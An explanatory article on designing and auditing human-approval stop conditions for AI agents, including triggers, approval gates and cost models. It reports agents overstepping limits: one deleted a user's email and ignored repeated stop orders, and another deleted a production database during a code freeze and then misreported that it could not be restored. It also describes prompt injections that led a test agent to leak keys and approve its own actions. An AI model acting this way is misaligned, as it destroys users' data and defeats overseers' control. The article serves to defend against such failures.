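# Human sign-off stop conditions for autonomous AI systems and how they can be independently audited

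## What is a human sign-off stop condition?

A human sign-off stop condition is a rule that makes an AI system halt in a defined situation and wait until a named person approves or rejects what it is about to do. For example, a firm might let an AI system read incoming mail, look up customers' files, and draft and send replies. The system can send internal messages without review, but an employee must read and approve each message to an outside address before it is sent. Some products already on sale have stops of this kind. Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, the guide to the company's agent product Work, describes a pause for approval before any action that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes something in an external system. Its first example is sending an email through Gmail or Outlook.

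The system in this example is an agent, meaning an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools, with limited human direction. The model only writes text. Ordinary software called a harness runs the tools, stores the agent's state and applies permissions. A tool call is the model's structured request to run one tool with given arguments, such as sending one email to one address. The harness gives the model its instructions, carries out any tool calls in the model's answer, reports the results to the model and repeats the process. A side effect is a change that running a tool makes to something outside the agent. For example, sending the reply has a side effect, but looking up the customer's file does not.

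Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, treats the model as untrusted and calls its reply "a request, not a decision". A sign-off stop uses software outside the model to hold an action after the model requests it and before it takes effect. In OpenAI's example for developers, an agent cancels customer orders, and the programmer marks the cancellation tool with the setting "needsApproval". The model can still conclude that order 123 should be cancelled, but the run pauses until a person approves or rejects the call.

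### The five parts

The rule "a person approves every external email" is too vague to be a stop condition. A programmer could not build it, and two employees could disagree about whether the agent had obeyed it. It leaves open whether a calendar invitation counts as an email, whether an intern may approve a letter to the firm's largest client, and what happens to a message that comes up for approval on Friday evening. A complete stop condition has five parts, which for this firm could read as follows.

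| Part | The email rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent calls the send tool with at least one recipient (To, Cc or Bcc) outside the firm's domain. Calendar invitations count. |
| Hold | The gate keeps the message and the harness saves the agent's state. Nothing leaves the firm. |
| What the approver sees | Every recipient, the full text, each attachment, the message the agent is answering, and the reason for the stop. |
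| Who may decide | The account manager for that customer or a deputy, signed in under their own name. |
| If nobody answers | After one working day the gate rejects the message and returns the draft to the account manager. |

The trigger detects the situation. This one checks only the addresses in the tool call, which software can compare with a list. A trigger such as "any sensitive email" would depend on a person's or model's judgment of what is sensitive.

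An approval gate is software that holds an action until someone approves or rejects it. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, describes how gates usually work in agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build harnesses. When a step requests human input, the framework suspends the run, saves its state, and resumes once a decision arrives. In OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide, the request appears at the level of the whole run, even when the call that needs approval comes from a second agent that has taken over the work from the first.

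Khan also defines when an action counts as done. An email counts as sent when the tool hands it over for delivery and can no longer take it back, which is after the draft is written and submitted to the gate. From this definition, Khan derives three guarantees that a hold must provide: nothing behind the gate happens between the pause and the decision, a rejected action never happens, and no action happens twice because the run resumed. Khan tested six widely used open-source frameworks against this standard, together with a matching one for cancellation and timeouts, and none met it in full.

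A sound gate helps only if the email has to pass through it. An agent that can also run scripts might bypass the gate by opening its own connection to a mail server. The stop condition therefore needs complete mediation, which means that every path to a side effect passes through the gate, including paths the designer did not anticipate.

The third part is what the approver sees on screen. Someone who sees only "Send reply to customer?" has not approved the wording or the attachment. One of Joshi's rules for harnesses is that the request should begin with the harness's own reason for the stop. This makes sense because the model's account of its plan is itself untrusted text. Approvers can also suffer from approval fatigue, meaning they pay less attention when they approve many requests, most of them harmless. At a firm that sends 300 outside emails a day, the approver may click through all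 of them and read very little. The firm can check for this with a planted test, in which it puts a request it knows to be bad among the real ones and sees whether the approver rejects it.

The approver is the person with authority to approve or reject a held action, and the rule must tie that authority to an identity. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an example in the email policy of a fictional firm. Under that policy, a signed-in person must approve an attachment before the agent sends it outside the firm, and permissions the agent obtains for itself do not count. One approval can cover several documents for the same recipient, so sign-off need not require a separate approval for every message.

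Finally, a sign-off stop needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers. The email rule above is fail-closed, which means that silence, a timeout or a fault leaves the action undone. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) instead defines a pause by the saved state of the run, a condition that ends the pause and an optional timeout, and the run resumes when the condition comes true or the time runs out. A developer who built a sign-off stop on that definition alone would still have to make sure that the resumed run did not send the email without approval. Khan's guarantees rule out the action during the pause but do not ensure that a decision will ever come. Joshi distinguishes "watched" turns, in which a person is there to answer questions, from unwatched ones, such as a job scheduled for three in the morning. If an agent meets the email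 rule in an unwatched turn, it has nobody to ask, so the message has to wait.

People sometimes also use "stop" for two other controls. A kill switch ends or cuts off a running system, whatever it is doing. An override lets a person who is watching a running system replace or reverse its decision. Unlike both, the sign-off stop holds the outside email even if no one is watching when the agent tries to send it.

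### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe a sign-off stop as keeping a "human in the loop". The phrase is older than AI agents. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds it in a review of artificial intelligence that M. J. Pedelty completed for NASA in 1965. Pedelty divided control systems roughly into those with a human in the loop and those without. Military planners later added a middle position. The US Air Force's 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, predicted that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring how machines carried out certain decisions and remaining able to override them.

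The vocabulary became widely known through the debate on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, describes three categories as commonly used. Two days after its release, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its first public policy on the subject, which has its own terms. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matches the directive's terms to the three categories. The last column of the table applies them to the email agent.

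| Human's place | Weapon | Pentagon term in 2012 | Email agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Selects targets and uses force only on a human command | Semi-autonomous | An outside message waits for approval |
| On the loop | Selects targets and uses force while an operator watches and can override | Human-supervised autonomous | Messages go out while an employee watches and can step in |
| Out of the loop | Selects targets and uses force with no human input | Autonomous | Messages go out and nobody watches |

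*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank CSIS, points out that the US Defense Department's policy never uses the phrase "human in the loop". Many people nevertheless believe that US policy requires a human in the loop for weapons, and Human Rights Watch's 2013 review credited the department's directive with recognising such a requirement for lethal force. Horowitz (2025), who had been the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, makes the same correction as CSIS in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written after the directive's 2023 update.

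The terms also describe how people use a system at least as much as what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself. Its maker, Anduril, has marketed it as having an "operator on the loop", but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to make the final decision on whether to engage, which puts the operator in the loop.

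DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the Pentagon should drop the vocabulary, partly because whether a human is in or on the loop depends on where one draws it. Adaptive cruise control, for example, adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver, who steers and sets the cruise control, is in the loop if it covers all of the driving, but on the loop if it covers only the management of speed and distance. Similarly, suppose an employee at the email firm approves a reply template once a month and the agent sends thousands of messages from it. The firm could reasonably say that a human is in the loop of its correspondence, although nobody reads the individual messages. A stop condition with all five parts is harder to reinterpret in this way because it specifies which action must wait and who decides.

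### Control and oversight

Legal texts tend to ask for "human oversight", a term that Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, complain people use interchangeably with "control". They reserve control for operational measures that work before or during a system's operation to prevent a failure. Oversight either takes place afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and is meant to detect failures, remedy them and create incentives to avoid the next one. The approval gate is control because it stops the bad email from being sent. A manager who reads the sent folder every Friday exercises oversight, and can apologise to the customer and tighten the rule, but only after the email has been sent. Some oversight helps prevent harm, such as an alarm that alerts staff to unusual activity, but Manheim and Homewood note that it can do so only if the staff have a control with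 which to intervene.

Whether a human check counts as oversight or as a control depends partly on how the system is described. In their example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end, one can treat the inspector as a separate overseer of the line, or treat the line and inspector as one system with a built-in control. They insist that the organisation state how its supervision works and what it is for. Adding a person is not enough, because a person whose job is to confirm a result the computer has already produced may supply only "a veneer of human oversight". The same concern appears in the debate over autonomous weapons, where Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous if a human is nominally on the loop but the supervision is too limited to matter.

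### The two-person rule

Sign-off rules long predate AI, and a famous one governs the launch of US nuclear missiles. When a Minuteman missile crew receives a launch order, both officers must compare its code with the code in a sealed envelope and agree that the order is valid. The envelope is in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of them. Each officer also holds one of two launch keys, and the slots are too far apart for one person to turn both keys at once. A crew in another launch control centre must verify the order in the same way and turn its own keys before the missiles can launch.

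This procedure has all five parts of a stop condition, and its default is fail-closed, since the missile stays put if either officer does nothing. The distance between the slots works like a gate outside the model, because the rule holds even if one of the officers wants to break it. Air Force policy also requires each officer to know the task well enough to notice when the other does something incorrect or unauthorised. Many office approval screens require less of the approver. But the officers check only that the order is authentic, and nothing in the procedure tests whether it is sane. Only the president can order a launch, and no second person has to agree. Businesses use milder versions of the rule. Banks split a vault's combination between employees, and Amazon Web Services lets a customer require several approvers from a chosen team before a protected operation runs.

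### What "independently auditable" means

A stop is independently auditable if someone outside the operator (the organisation that runs the agent), such as a customer, insurer or regulator, can check whether the stop worked, using records that the operator could not secretly alter or omit. The agent's own log is not enough. If it lists forty outside emails, each with an approval, it would look the same if the agent had also sent a forty-first without approval and not recorded it. Zhao and colleagues prove a general form of this point, and *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what records of decisions must preserve, relies on their result. Digitally signing the log does not solve the problem, because a signature protects existing entries but cannot reveal a missing one.

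The auditor therefore needs a log of the agent's actions from a system the agent does not control. For email this can be the mail gateway, the server that every outgoing message must pass through, which would have counted forty-one messages. A delivery entry in the gateway's log proves that a message left, but not that anyone approved it. To check approval, the auditor needs a grant, which is a record, issued by a system other than the agent, that a person authorised a specific action, such as sending this attachment to this recipient. A click on "approve" in the agent's own chat window is not a grant, because the only evidence of it comes from the software under audit. The auditor can then match deliveries to grants one by one, and any delivery by the agent that has no grant is an email that was sent without the required sign-off.

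How independent these records are depends on whom the auditor distrusts. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, the firm's IT department exports the gateway log and its identity team exports the grants. Both are separate from the agent and the team that runs it, but an outsider who suspects the whole firm would want a copy held outside the firm.

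## In which situations should an AI system have to stop and ask?

A firm that wants a person to approve its agent's riskier actions must first decide which actions those are. A trigger that covers too few actions lets harmful ones go through unseen, while one that covers too many causes approval fatigue through constant interruptions. Designers use a handful of trigger types, and most working systems combine several.

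### Kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a fixed list of action types, like the one in Mistral's guide to Work. Software can apply such a list without understanding the action, because it only has to check which tool the agent called. But a list ignores circumstances. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) object in *Safety Sentry* that rules for whole categories treat writing to a scratch file like wiping every user's home folder. A list can also include actions that a designer wants a person to see regardless of the likely harm, such as an agent's attempt to improve or copy itself.

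Another approach is to consider what would happen if the action were a mistake. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they would do. Neither measure is enough alone. Permanently deleting a duplicate thumbnail is irreversible but does almost no harm. A wrong price in an online shop takes a minute to correct, but the shop may sell a thousand items at that price first.

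Money and volume limits are cruder and easier to check. An agent might have to ask before any payment over $500, or before its hundredth email in an hour. A limit on single actions should be paired with a limit on the total, since an agent could otherwise split one large payment into ten small ones. Many written triggers imply a limit without specifying it. Chen and colleagues include "large payment" among the actions that need a final confirmation even when someone has authorised them on paper, but they give no figure for "large".

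With a low-confidence trigger, the system stops and asks when a model's confidence that an action is acceptable falls below a threshold. This can catch situations that nobody thought to list. It is only as good as the model's estimate, though, and a model that mistakes a forged invoice for a real one may be so confident that the system doesn't ask.

Finally, an agent can ask because no written rule covers its planned action. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal et al., 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web and runs code for its user. The user can list permitted websites, and the agent needs explicit approval to visit any other.

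### Deny, allow, then ask

When several rules apply to one action, the order in which the system checks them matters. In the usual order, which Huang and Zhou describe, the system first checks the deny rules and blocks any action that matches one. It then checks the allow rules and lets low-risk actions through. All other actions go to a person.

Suppose the email firm from the earlier example forbids its agent to send the payroll file outside the firm, but allows it to reply to existing customers without review. A reply to a customer with the payroll file attached matches both rules. Because the deny rule comes first, the agent can't send the message. Sending actions that match no rule to a person matters just as much. If the firm gives the agent a new tool for sending text messages and forgets to write a rule for it, every text message goes to an approver. If anything not on an "ask" list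 could go ahead instead, the agent would send texts unsupervised until somebody noticed.

Many systems add a middle level between acting freely and waiting for approval. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a page of design guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends three tiers. The system takes low-risk, reversible actions on its own. It also goes ahead with medium-risk actions, but notifies an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions are blocked until a person approves them. AWS also recommends automatically filtering out actions that break policy before they reach a reviewer, which serves the same purpose as the deny rules.

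The notify tier is easy to overrate because the person may learn of an action only as it happens or shortly afterwards, which makes it mostly oversight in Manheim and Homewood's terms. It suits actions that someone can still correct at that point, such as a changed calendar entry, but it would be useless for an email to a journalist.

How finely to classify actions is a practical question with no general answer. Huang and Zhou warn that a coarse classification blocks safe actions, while a very fine one is hard to maintain.

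### What asking is worth

To place an action in a tier, a designer has to compare the cost of asking with the harm it might prevent. A good starting point is a small mathematical model by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. They wanted to know when a robot has reason to let a person switch it off. The robot has an action in mind that is worth some amount U to the person, where U may be negative. The robot does not know U and has only a range of possibilities with a probability for each. It has three moves:

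- act at once, which gives the person U
- switch itself off, which gives 0
- announce the action and wait, after which the person either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off

The last move is a sign-off stop in miniature. Write E[U] for the average of U over all the possibilities. A robot that never asks should act if E[U] is positive and switch itself off if it is negative, so the best it can achieve is max(E[U], 0), the larger of E[U] and zero. A rational and informed person does better. This person allows the action exactly when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], and

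E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The two sides differ because the person can sort the good cases from the bad ones, whereas the robot has to make one choice for all of them. If a payment has a 99% chance of earning a firm $200 and a 1% chance of losing it $10,000, paying without asking is worth $198 − $100 = $98 on average. Asking is worth $198, because the person stops the bad payments and lets the good ones through. The $100 gained by asking equals the chance of harm multiplied by the loss.

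If the robot is certain that the action is good, asking a rational person neither gains nor loses anything. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' plots, the gain from asking rises as the robot becomes less certain of U and shrinks as its average estimate of U moves away from zero in either direction.

Real approvers make mistakes, which the same researchers model by having the person allow the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). When β is close to zero, the person is almost perfectly rational, and as β grows, the decision approaches a coin toss. Mistakes are most likely when little is at stake. With such a person, a robot that is fairly sure of itself can do better by not asking. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also show that asking is never the best move if the person's answer has no connection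 with U, as when an approver clicks "approve" on everything.

In the game asking is free, but in an office it takes up the approver's time and delays the work. Suppose that an action is harmful with probability p and would then cost L, and that it is otherwise worth B. The approver rejects a harmful action with probability d, and each interruption costs c. For the moment, assume that the approver never rejects a harmless action. Then the averages are:

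- without asking: (1 − p)B − pL
- with asking: (1 − p)B − p(1 − d)L − c

Subtracting the first from the second leaves pdL − c. The agent should therefore ask when

p × d × L > c.

Two cases with invented figures show how far apart the answers can be.

| | Large supplier payment | Small customer refund |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm (p) | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance the approver rejects a harmful one (d) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
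| Loss if harmful (L) | $10,000 | $200 |
| Cost of interrupting (c) | $5 | $5 |
| Expected saving (p × d × L) | $70 | $0.14 |
| Decision | Ask | Do not ask |

The supplier payment would be worth asking about even if the approver caught only one in fifteen harmful payments. Asking about the refund would cost five dollars per request and save only 20 cents, even with a perfect approver.

The formula also gives a money limit, since the agent should ask when L exceeds c/(p × d). With p at 1% and the other figures unchanged, the limit is about $714. With p at 0.1%, it is about $7,143. Of these figures, p is the one a firm is least likely to know, because a new agent has not yet made enough mistakes to estimate it from. The value of d is also uncertain, and it falls as requests pile up. A needless request therefore costs more than the five dollars in the table, because it also makes the approver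 a little worse at catching the next bad action.

The formula leaves out wrongful rejections. If the approver rejects a share r of the harmless actions, asking also costs (1 − p) × r × B. For a supplier payment worth $200, an approver who wrongly rejects one in twenty harmless actions adds $9.90, which does not change the decision. Wrongful rejections could change the decision for an action with a large benefit and a small chance of harm.

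The formula also compares asking only with acting, but some actions are so dangerous that the better alternative is to do nothing. Suppose a payment is equally likely to bring in $200 or lose $10,000. An approver who misses three in ten harmful payments would let through an average loss of $1,500 per request, far more than the good payments could earn. The system should therefore have deny rules that refuse such payments without asking anyone. Averages are also a poor guide when a loss would ruin the firm, so the firm may reasonably require the system to ask even when the formula favors acting.

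### Systems that automate the trigger

Two published systems use a model to decide which actions need human approval, instead of having someone compute p and L by hand for every click an agent makes. They differ in how they divide these decisions between fixed rules and judgment.

Magentic-UI uses a component called ActionGuard, in which the developer labels each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user before uploading a file, which is always irreversible, but scrolls down a page without asking because that is never irreversible. Clicking a button is labelled "maybe" because it might do almost anything. A separate language model judges the "maybe" actions, based on the proposed action and the history of the task. It is instructed to require approval if the action raises safety or security concerns, makes changes that are hard to undo, damages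 data or privacy, or affects other people. It must answer only "YES" or "NO", and should require approval when unsure.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the whole system on 24 adversarial scenarios. Some were direct requests to do something risky, such as reading a private security key. Others used fake browser updates or prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or file to hijack the agent. None of the attacks succeeded with the default settings. With the safeguards switched off, prompt injections led the agent to leak private keys, search email for one-time login codes and, in one case, log into its own web interface and approve its own actions.

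This is good evidence for the safeguards as a group, but it gives no error rate for the judge. The agent also ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no real passwords or keys, and used a fresh browser not logged in to anything. In one scenario, the user asked it to print the system's environment variables, where programs often keep secret keys. The recorded result is that the agent printed them and that none were sensitive. There is no mention of a request for approval.

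A study with 12 users suggests which approval requests people find worthwhile. The participants had the agent order a pizza, among other tasks. Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to the shopping cart, while four endorsed approval for payments. Three found it excessive to approve a new plan when they had just requested the change. These opinions fit the formula well, since an item in a cart costs nothing until somebody pays for it. But the group was small, and two participants wanted more approvals than were strictly necessary.

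Safety Sentry leaves less to fixed categories. It is a small language model that reviews every action an agent proposes and chooses between execute, ask and refuse. It sees the user's task, the agent's earlier steps, the proposed tool call and any stored notes about the user's preferences. For each action it produces three probabilities, p(execute), p(ask) and p(refuse). If refusal is the most probable, the system refuses. Otherwise it computes

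q = p(execute) / (p(execute) + p(ask))

and executes the action if q is at least a threshold τ (the Greek letter tau). If q is lower, it asks. Suppose the probabilities are 0.55 for execute, 0.35 for ask and 0.10 for refuse. Then q is 0.61. With τ at 0.68 the agent has to ask, and with τ at 0.50 it can go ahead. An operator can make the system more or less cautious by changing this one number, without retraining the model, and the change never turns a refusal into an action.

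Chen and colleagues built their training data by running agents on real office software, including programs for team chat, medical records and passwords, and added examples from five public benchmarks. Two language models labelled each of the 9,203 steps using a list of fourteen triggers, and the researchers settled the disagreements. They also checked all 1,436 steps in the test set and report 92% human agreement.

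With the threshold τ set to 0.68, Safety Sentry chose the right response in 91.0% of test cases. It asked about 5.1% of the actions it should have simply executed, and executed 5.0% of those it should have asked about. Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate general-purpose model in the comparison, scored 72.7% and executed 14.8% of the actions it should have asked about. The researchers picked 0.68 because it gave the best balance on the test set. Choosing a threshold this way can inflate a system's scores, so they repeated the evaluation with a threshold chosen on separate data, and the results barely changed.

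The comparison still favours Safety Sentry, because it was trained on thousands of examples labelled by the same rules as the test, and the other models were not. A fairer test used an email service that the researchers had kept out of training. Safety Sentry's accuracy there was 85.4%, against 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. It executed 7.7% of the actions it should have asked about, compared with 20.5% for Claude, but it also asked more needless questions (16.5% against 11.5%).

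The best threshold also varied with the software, from 0.78 for the password manager to 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a customer-support system, as the cost formula would suggest. At d = 0.7 and c = $5, an action that could lose $10,000 is worth a question if the chance of harm is above 0.07%, while one that could lose $200 is worth a question only above 3.6%. A single threshold for a whole service makes sense if mistakes there cost roughly the same. It works badly for a payments system, where one tool call may move $20 and the next $200,000. A 5% error rate that is tolerable for calendar entries is much too high for the largest transfers, so a fixed rule should send those to a person regardless of the model's risk estimate.

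Anthropic has gone further and uses a classifier in place of many human approvals. This raises the separate question of whether people or models catch more bad actions.

### Do agents ask when no rule makes them?

Two tests from 2026 suggest that designers can't yet drop written triggers and rely on a capable model to know when it should check with a human, such as before deleting a customer's files.

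*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, purchases and similar matters. In the main test, each model saw a proposed action and chose whether to act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks that the models had to carry out with simulated tools, always with the option of asking the user a question. Every model asked less often when carrying out tasks than when judging proposed actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but in only 4.2% of the tasks. The experiment cannot identify the cause of the drop because the two settings differed in several ways, including that the tasks never mentioned permission. Still, the results make a model's answers about when it would ask weak evidence of what it will do.

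*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks that differed in one detail. The agent should act in one version and should refuse or ask for clarification in the other, where the detail makes acting wrong. Either response counts as correct, so the test measures restraint more than asking. The best model got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back.

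More worrying for sign-off stops, the models were no more careful when an action would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5% of cases that involved a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of cases that only required a report. In one task, three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 and failed only because the simulated account lacked the money. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Where the warning sign appeared during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it in a tool's output.

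Written rules make a large difference. Pochampally gave three of the models cases in which an explicit policy settled whether to act or ask, and they scored between 97.3% and 100%. All six errors were unnecessary questions. These results show that much of the trouble comes from making the model guess what needs permission. A firm that writes "ask before paying any supplier for the first time" will probably get better behaviour than one that writes "use good judgment with payments", even before it builds a gate. The scores do not show that a firm can leave enforcement to the model, because the cases were synthetic, the policies were clear, and nobody was trying to trick the models into breaking them.

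### When nobody answers

A trigger can fire at the right moment and still fail if the approver is unavailable. AWS lists approval workflows without a timeout as a common mistake, because the agent can stall indefinitely. It recommends sending an unanswered request to a second reviewer or having the agent "fall back to safe defaults".

The safe default for a sign-off stop is nearly always to fail closed, so that an unanswered request is refused. In the Off-Switch Game, refusing has the same result as switching the robot off, which is worth zero. If silence counts as approval, the result is U, as though the robot had never asked. Suppose that a fifth of requests expire unanswered and the actions go ahead. The approver's chance of stopping a harmful action then drops from 0.7 to 0.56, because nobody examines those requests. The real chance is likely to be lower, because unanswered requests cluster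 at night and on holidays, and an attacker who has hijacked the agent with a prompt injection could choose such a time, for example by having it submit a fraudulent payment on Christmas Eve.

Fail-closed rules can delay harmless work. A supplier may charge interest, or employees may go unpaid over a weekend. Escalation can reduce these delays by alerting a deputy well before the deadline, so that the request expires only if the deputy does not answer either. For a few actions, such as blocking a stolen company card, doing nothing is the dangerous choice. It is better to write an allow rule for these protective actions and notify a person afterwards. The system can then still treat silence as a refusal for every request that reaches the gate.

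Approvals also need a time limit. A manager may approve an invoice on Friday that the supplier withdraws on Saturday. One of Chen and colleagues' triggers is an action that relies on a state nobody has checked, such as approving a version of a document that may have changed. An old approval creates the same problem if the agent can use it days later.

### A stop condition for a payments agent

The following rule is for a firm whose agent pays suppliers' invoices. The figures are illustrative, and a real firm would set its own.

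| Part | The payments rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | Every payment the agent starts from any of the firm's accounts, with any tool and in any currency. |
| Deny | The gate rejects payments to accounts on the firm's blocked list. It also rejects any attempt by the agent to change the supplier list, the limits or this rule. |
| Allow | A payment needs no approval if all of these hold: the recipient's account number has been on the supplier list, unchanged, for at least 30 days; the supplier and amount match an invoice and a purchase order; the amount is at most $700; the agent's payments to this supplier over seven days, including this one, total at most $2,000; its payments to all suppliers that day total at most $10,000. |
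| Trigger | Any payment that the gate neither denies nor allows. If the gate cannot complete a check, the payment counts as not allowed. |
| Hold | The gate keeps the payment instruction. The bank receives nothing. |
| What the approver sees | The condition that the payment failed; the recipient's name and account number; the amount; the invoice and purchase order; the agent's payments to this supplier in the past 90 days. The agent's own explanation comes last, under a label that identifies it. |
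| Who may decide | Up to $10,000, one finance manager, signed in under their own name. Above that, two finance managers. Nobody may approve a payment to themselves or to a supplier whose details they entered. |
| If nobody answers | After four working hours the gate alerts a deputy. One working day after the request, it rejects the payment and tells the employee responsible for the invoice. |
| Life of an approval | An approval covers one payment of the stated amount to the stated account. It lapses after 24 hours. |
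| Notice | Every evening the gate sends the finance managers a list of the payments that went ahead without approval. |

The $700 limit comes from the cost formula, assuming a 1% chance of harm, a detection rate of 0.7 for the approver and a cost of $5 per interruption. The 1% figure is probably too high for a known supplier with a matching invoice. A firm that found only one harmful payment in a thousand could use its records to justify a limit ten times as high.

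Under this rule, a $640 bill from a familiar supplier goes through. If the supplier's bank details changed yesterday, the same bill waits, because a fraudster may have sent the new details. If the supplier splits a $9,000 job into thirteen bills of about $692, the first two go through. The third takes the weekly total past $2,000, so a manager reviews it and sees the pattern.

The manager should receive a request that "yes" or "no" can settle. In Pochampally's follow-up test, an automatic "yes" to a model's simple permission question led to the action 97.5% of the time. The figure fell to 33.3% when the question was about timing, since "yes" does not answer "now or on Monday?" This is a reason to have the gate write the request from the payment instruction instead of using the agent's wording.

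### Words that stay ambiguous

The payments rule avoids the words "irreversible" and "external", although most discussions of sign-off stops depend on them. Both are hard to pin down.

Whether an action is reversible can depend on when someone notices it. Pochampally contrasts deleting a file permanently with moving it to a trash folder that keeps it for 30 days. The move can be undone only during those 30 days. Reversal can also depend on other people. A bank may recover a mistaken transfer if the recipient still has the money and cooperates. Some changes are only partly reversible. The owner of a web page can restore its old address, but not the visits lost while the link was broken. A rule is clearer if it states who must be able to undo the action and within what period, as in "an employee of the firm can undo it alone within seven days".

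The word "external" causes similar trouble. A contractor may have an address at the firm's own domain, while a subsidiary may use a different domain. An internal mailing list may include an outside lawyer. A payment to the firm's own account at another bank leaves the first bank but stays within the firm. The rule above instead depends on whether the account number is on a list.

Even the term "payment" is unclear in some cases. An agent that signs up for a free trial pays nothing, but the firm will owe money next month unless someone cancels. A purchase order creates a debt without moving any money. The rule as written covers neither case, so the firm would need a second rule for commitments to pay.

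Instructions to a model judge have the same problem. An example in the ActionGuard prompt exempts "code that is not harmful or creating or opening files" from approval. This could mean that code that creates files never needs approval, or that it always does.

People disagree about the cases as well as the words. Three computer science students labelled Pochampally's scenarios, and their agreement on whether the agent should act or do something else was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In eight of twelve scenarios where the user had not requested the action, most of the students would have let the agent go ahead, while the models treated the lack of a request as close to a prohibition. A firm should therefore expect its own managers to disagree about a draft rule. It can easily test the rule by giving several of them the same twenty past payments and asking which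 ones should have required sign-off, then rewrite the rule wherever their answers differ.

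## Where in the system should the stop be placed?

A firm that has written a payments rule still has to choose which part of the system will enforce it. It can put the rule in the agent's instructions, rely on behavior the model learned in training, or have the harness check each tool call. It can also keep the bank credentials in a separate gate that pays only after approval. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers have moved abilities from the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) to its context (the text it reads) and then to the harness. A stop can be placed in any of these three layers or, like the payment gate, outside them.

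The table shows one clause of the payments rule, "ask before paying a supplier whose bank details changed in the last 30 days", in each place the stop could go.

| Place | Form of the rule | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A sentence in the agent's instructions | The sentence stays in the text the model reads, and the model obeys it every time. |
| Training | A general habit of checking before risky payments | The model sees that this payment is risky, and the habit holds in a case that training may not have covered. |
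| Harness | Code that inspects each tool call | Every payment goes through a call that the code inspects, and nobody has loosened or switched off the check. |
| Outside gate | A separate service with the only working bank credential | The agent can reach no other credential, and the gate itself works correctly. |

### An instruction in the prompt

An instruction takes a minute to write and can cover situations that software cannot detect, such as an invoice that looks odd. Models can also follow clear instructions well, as they did in Pochampally's cases with an explicit policy. But in those cases the policy was in the model's immediate context, which is not always true during a long run.

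In February 2026 an agent began deleting Summer Yue's email without permission. Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, was running the agent at home on a Mac mini with OpenClaw, a program for always-on personal agents. Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to" (Yue's account, reproduced in Willison, 2026). The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026). The real inbox was much bigger. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a run exceeds that limit, the harness replaces older text with a shorter summary, a process called compaction. Yue's explanation is that compaction removed the instruction.

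Yue used a phone to send the agent three stop orders between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, but it kept running commands to clear out old mail. It stopped only when Yue reached the computer and killed the agent's processes, as a message in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* confirms. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The lower figure seems more likely, since one of the commands in Yue's screenshot spared recent messages and those on a list to keep.

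The stop existed only in the prompt. No software between the agent and the mailbox held delete commands until Yue answered, so the stop was lost when compaction removed the instruction. The weeks of success on the test inbox were weak evidence that the stop would work, because that inbox was apparently too small to trigger compaction. A harness could restore the instruction after every compaction, which would address this particular cause, but the stop would still depend on the model obeying it.

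In July 2025, an agent from Replit, which builds and hosts software from users' written requests, broke a similar instruction. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out the product and had declared a "code and action freeze". The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back, but he recovered it himself.

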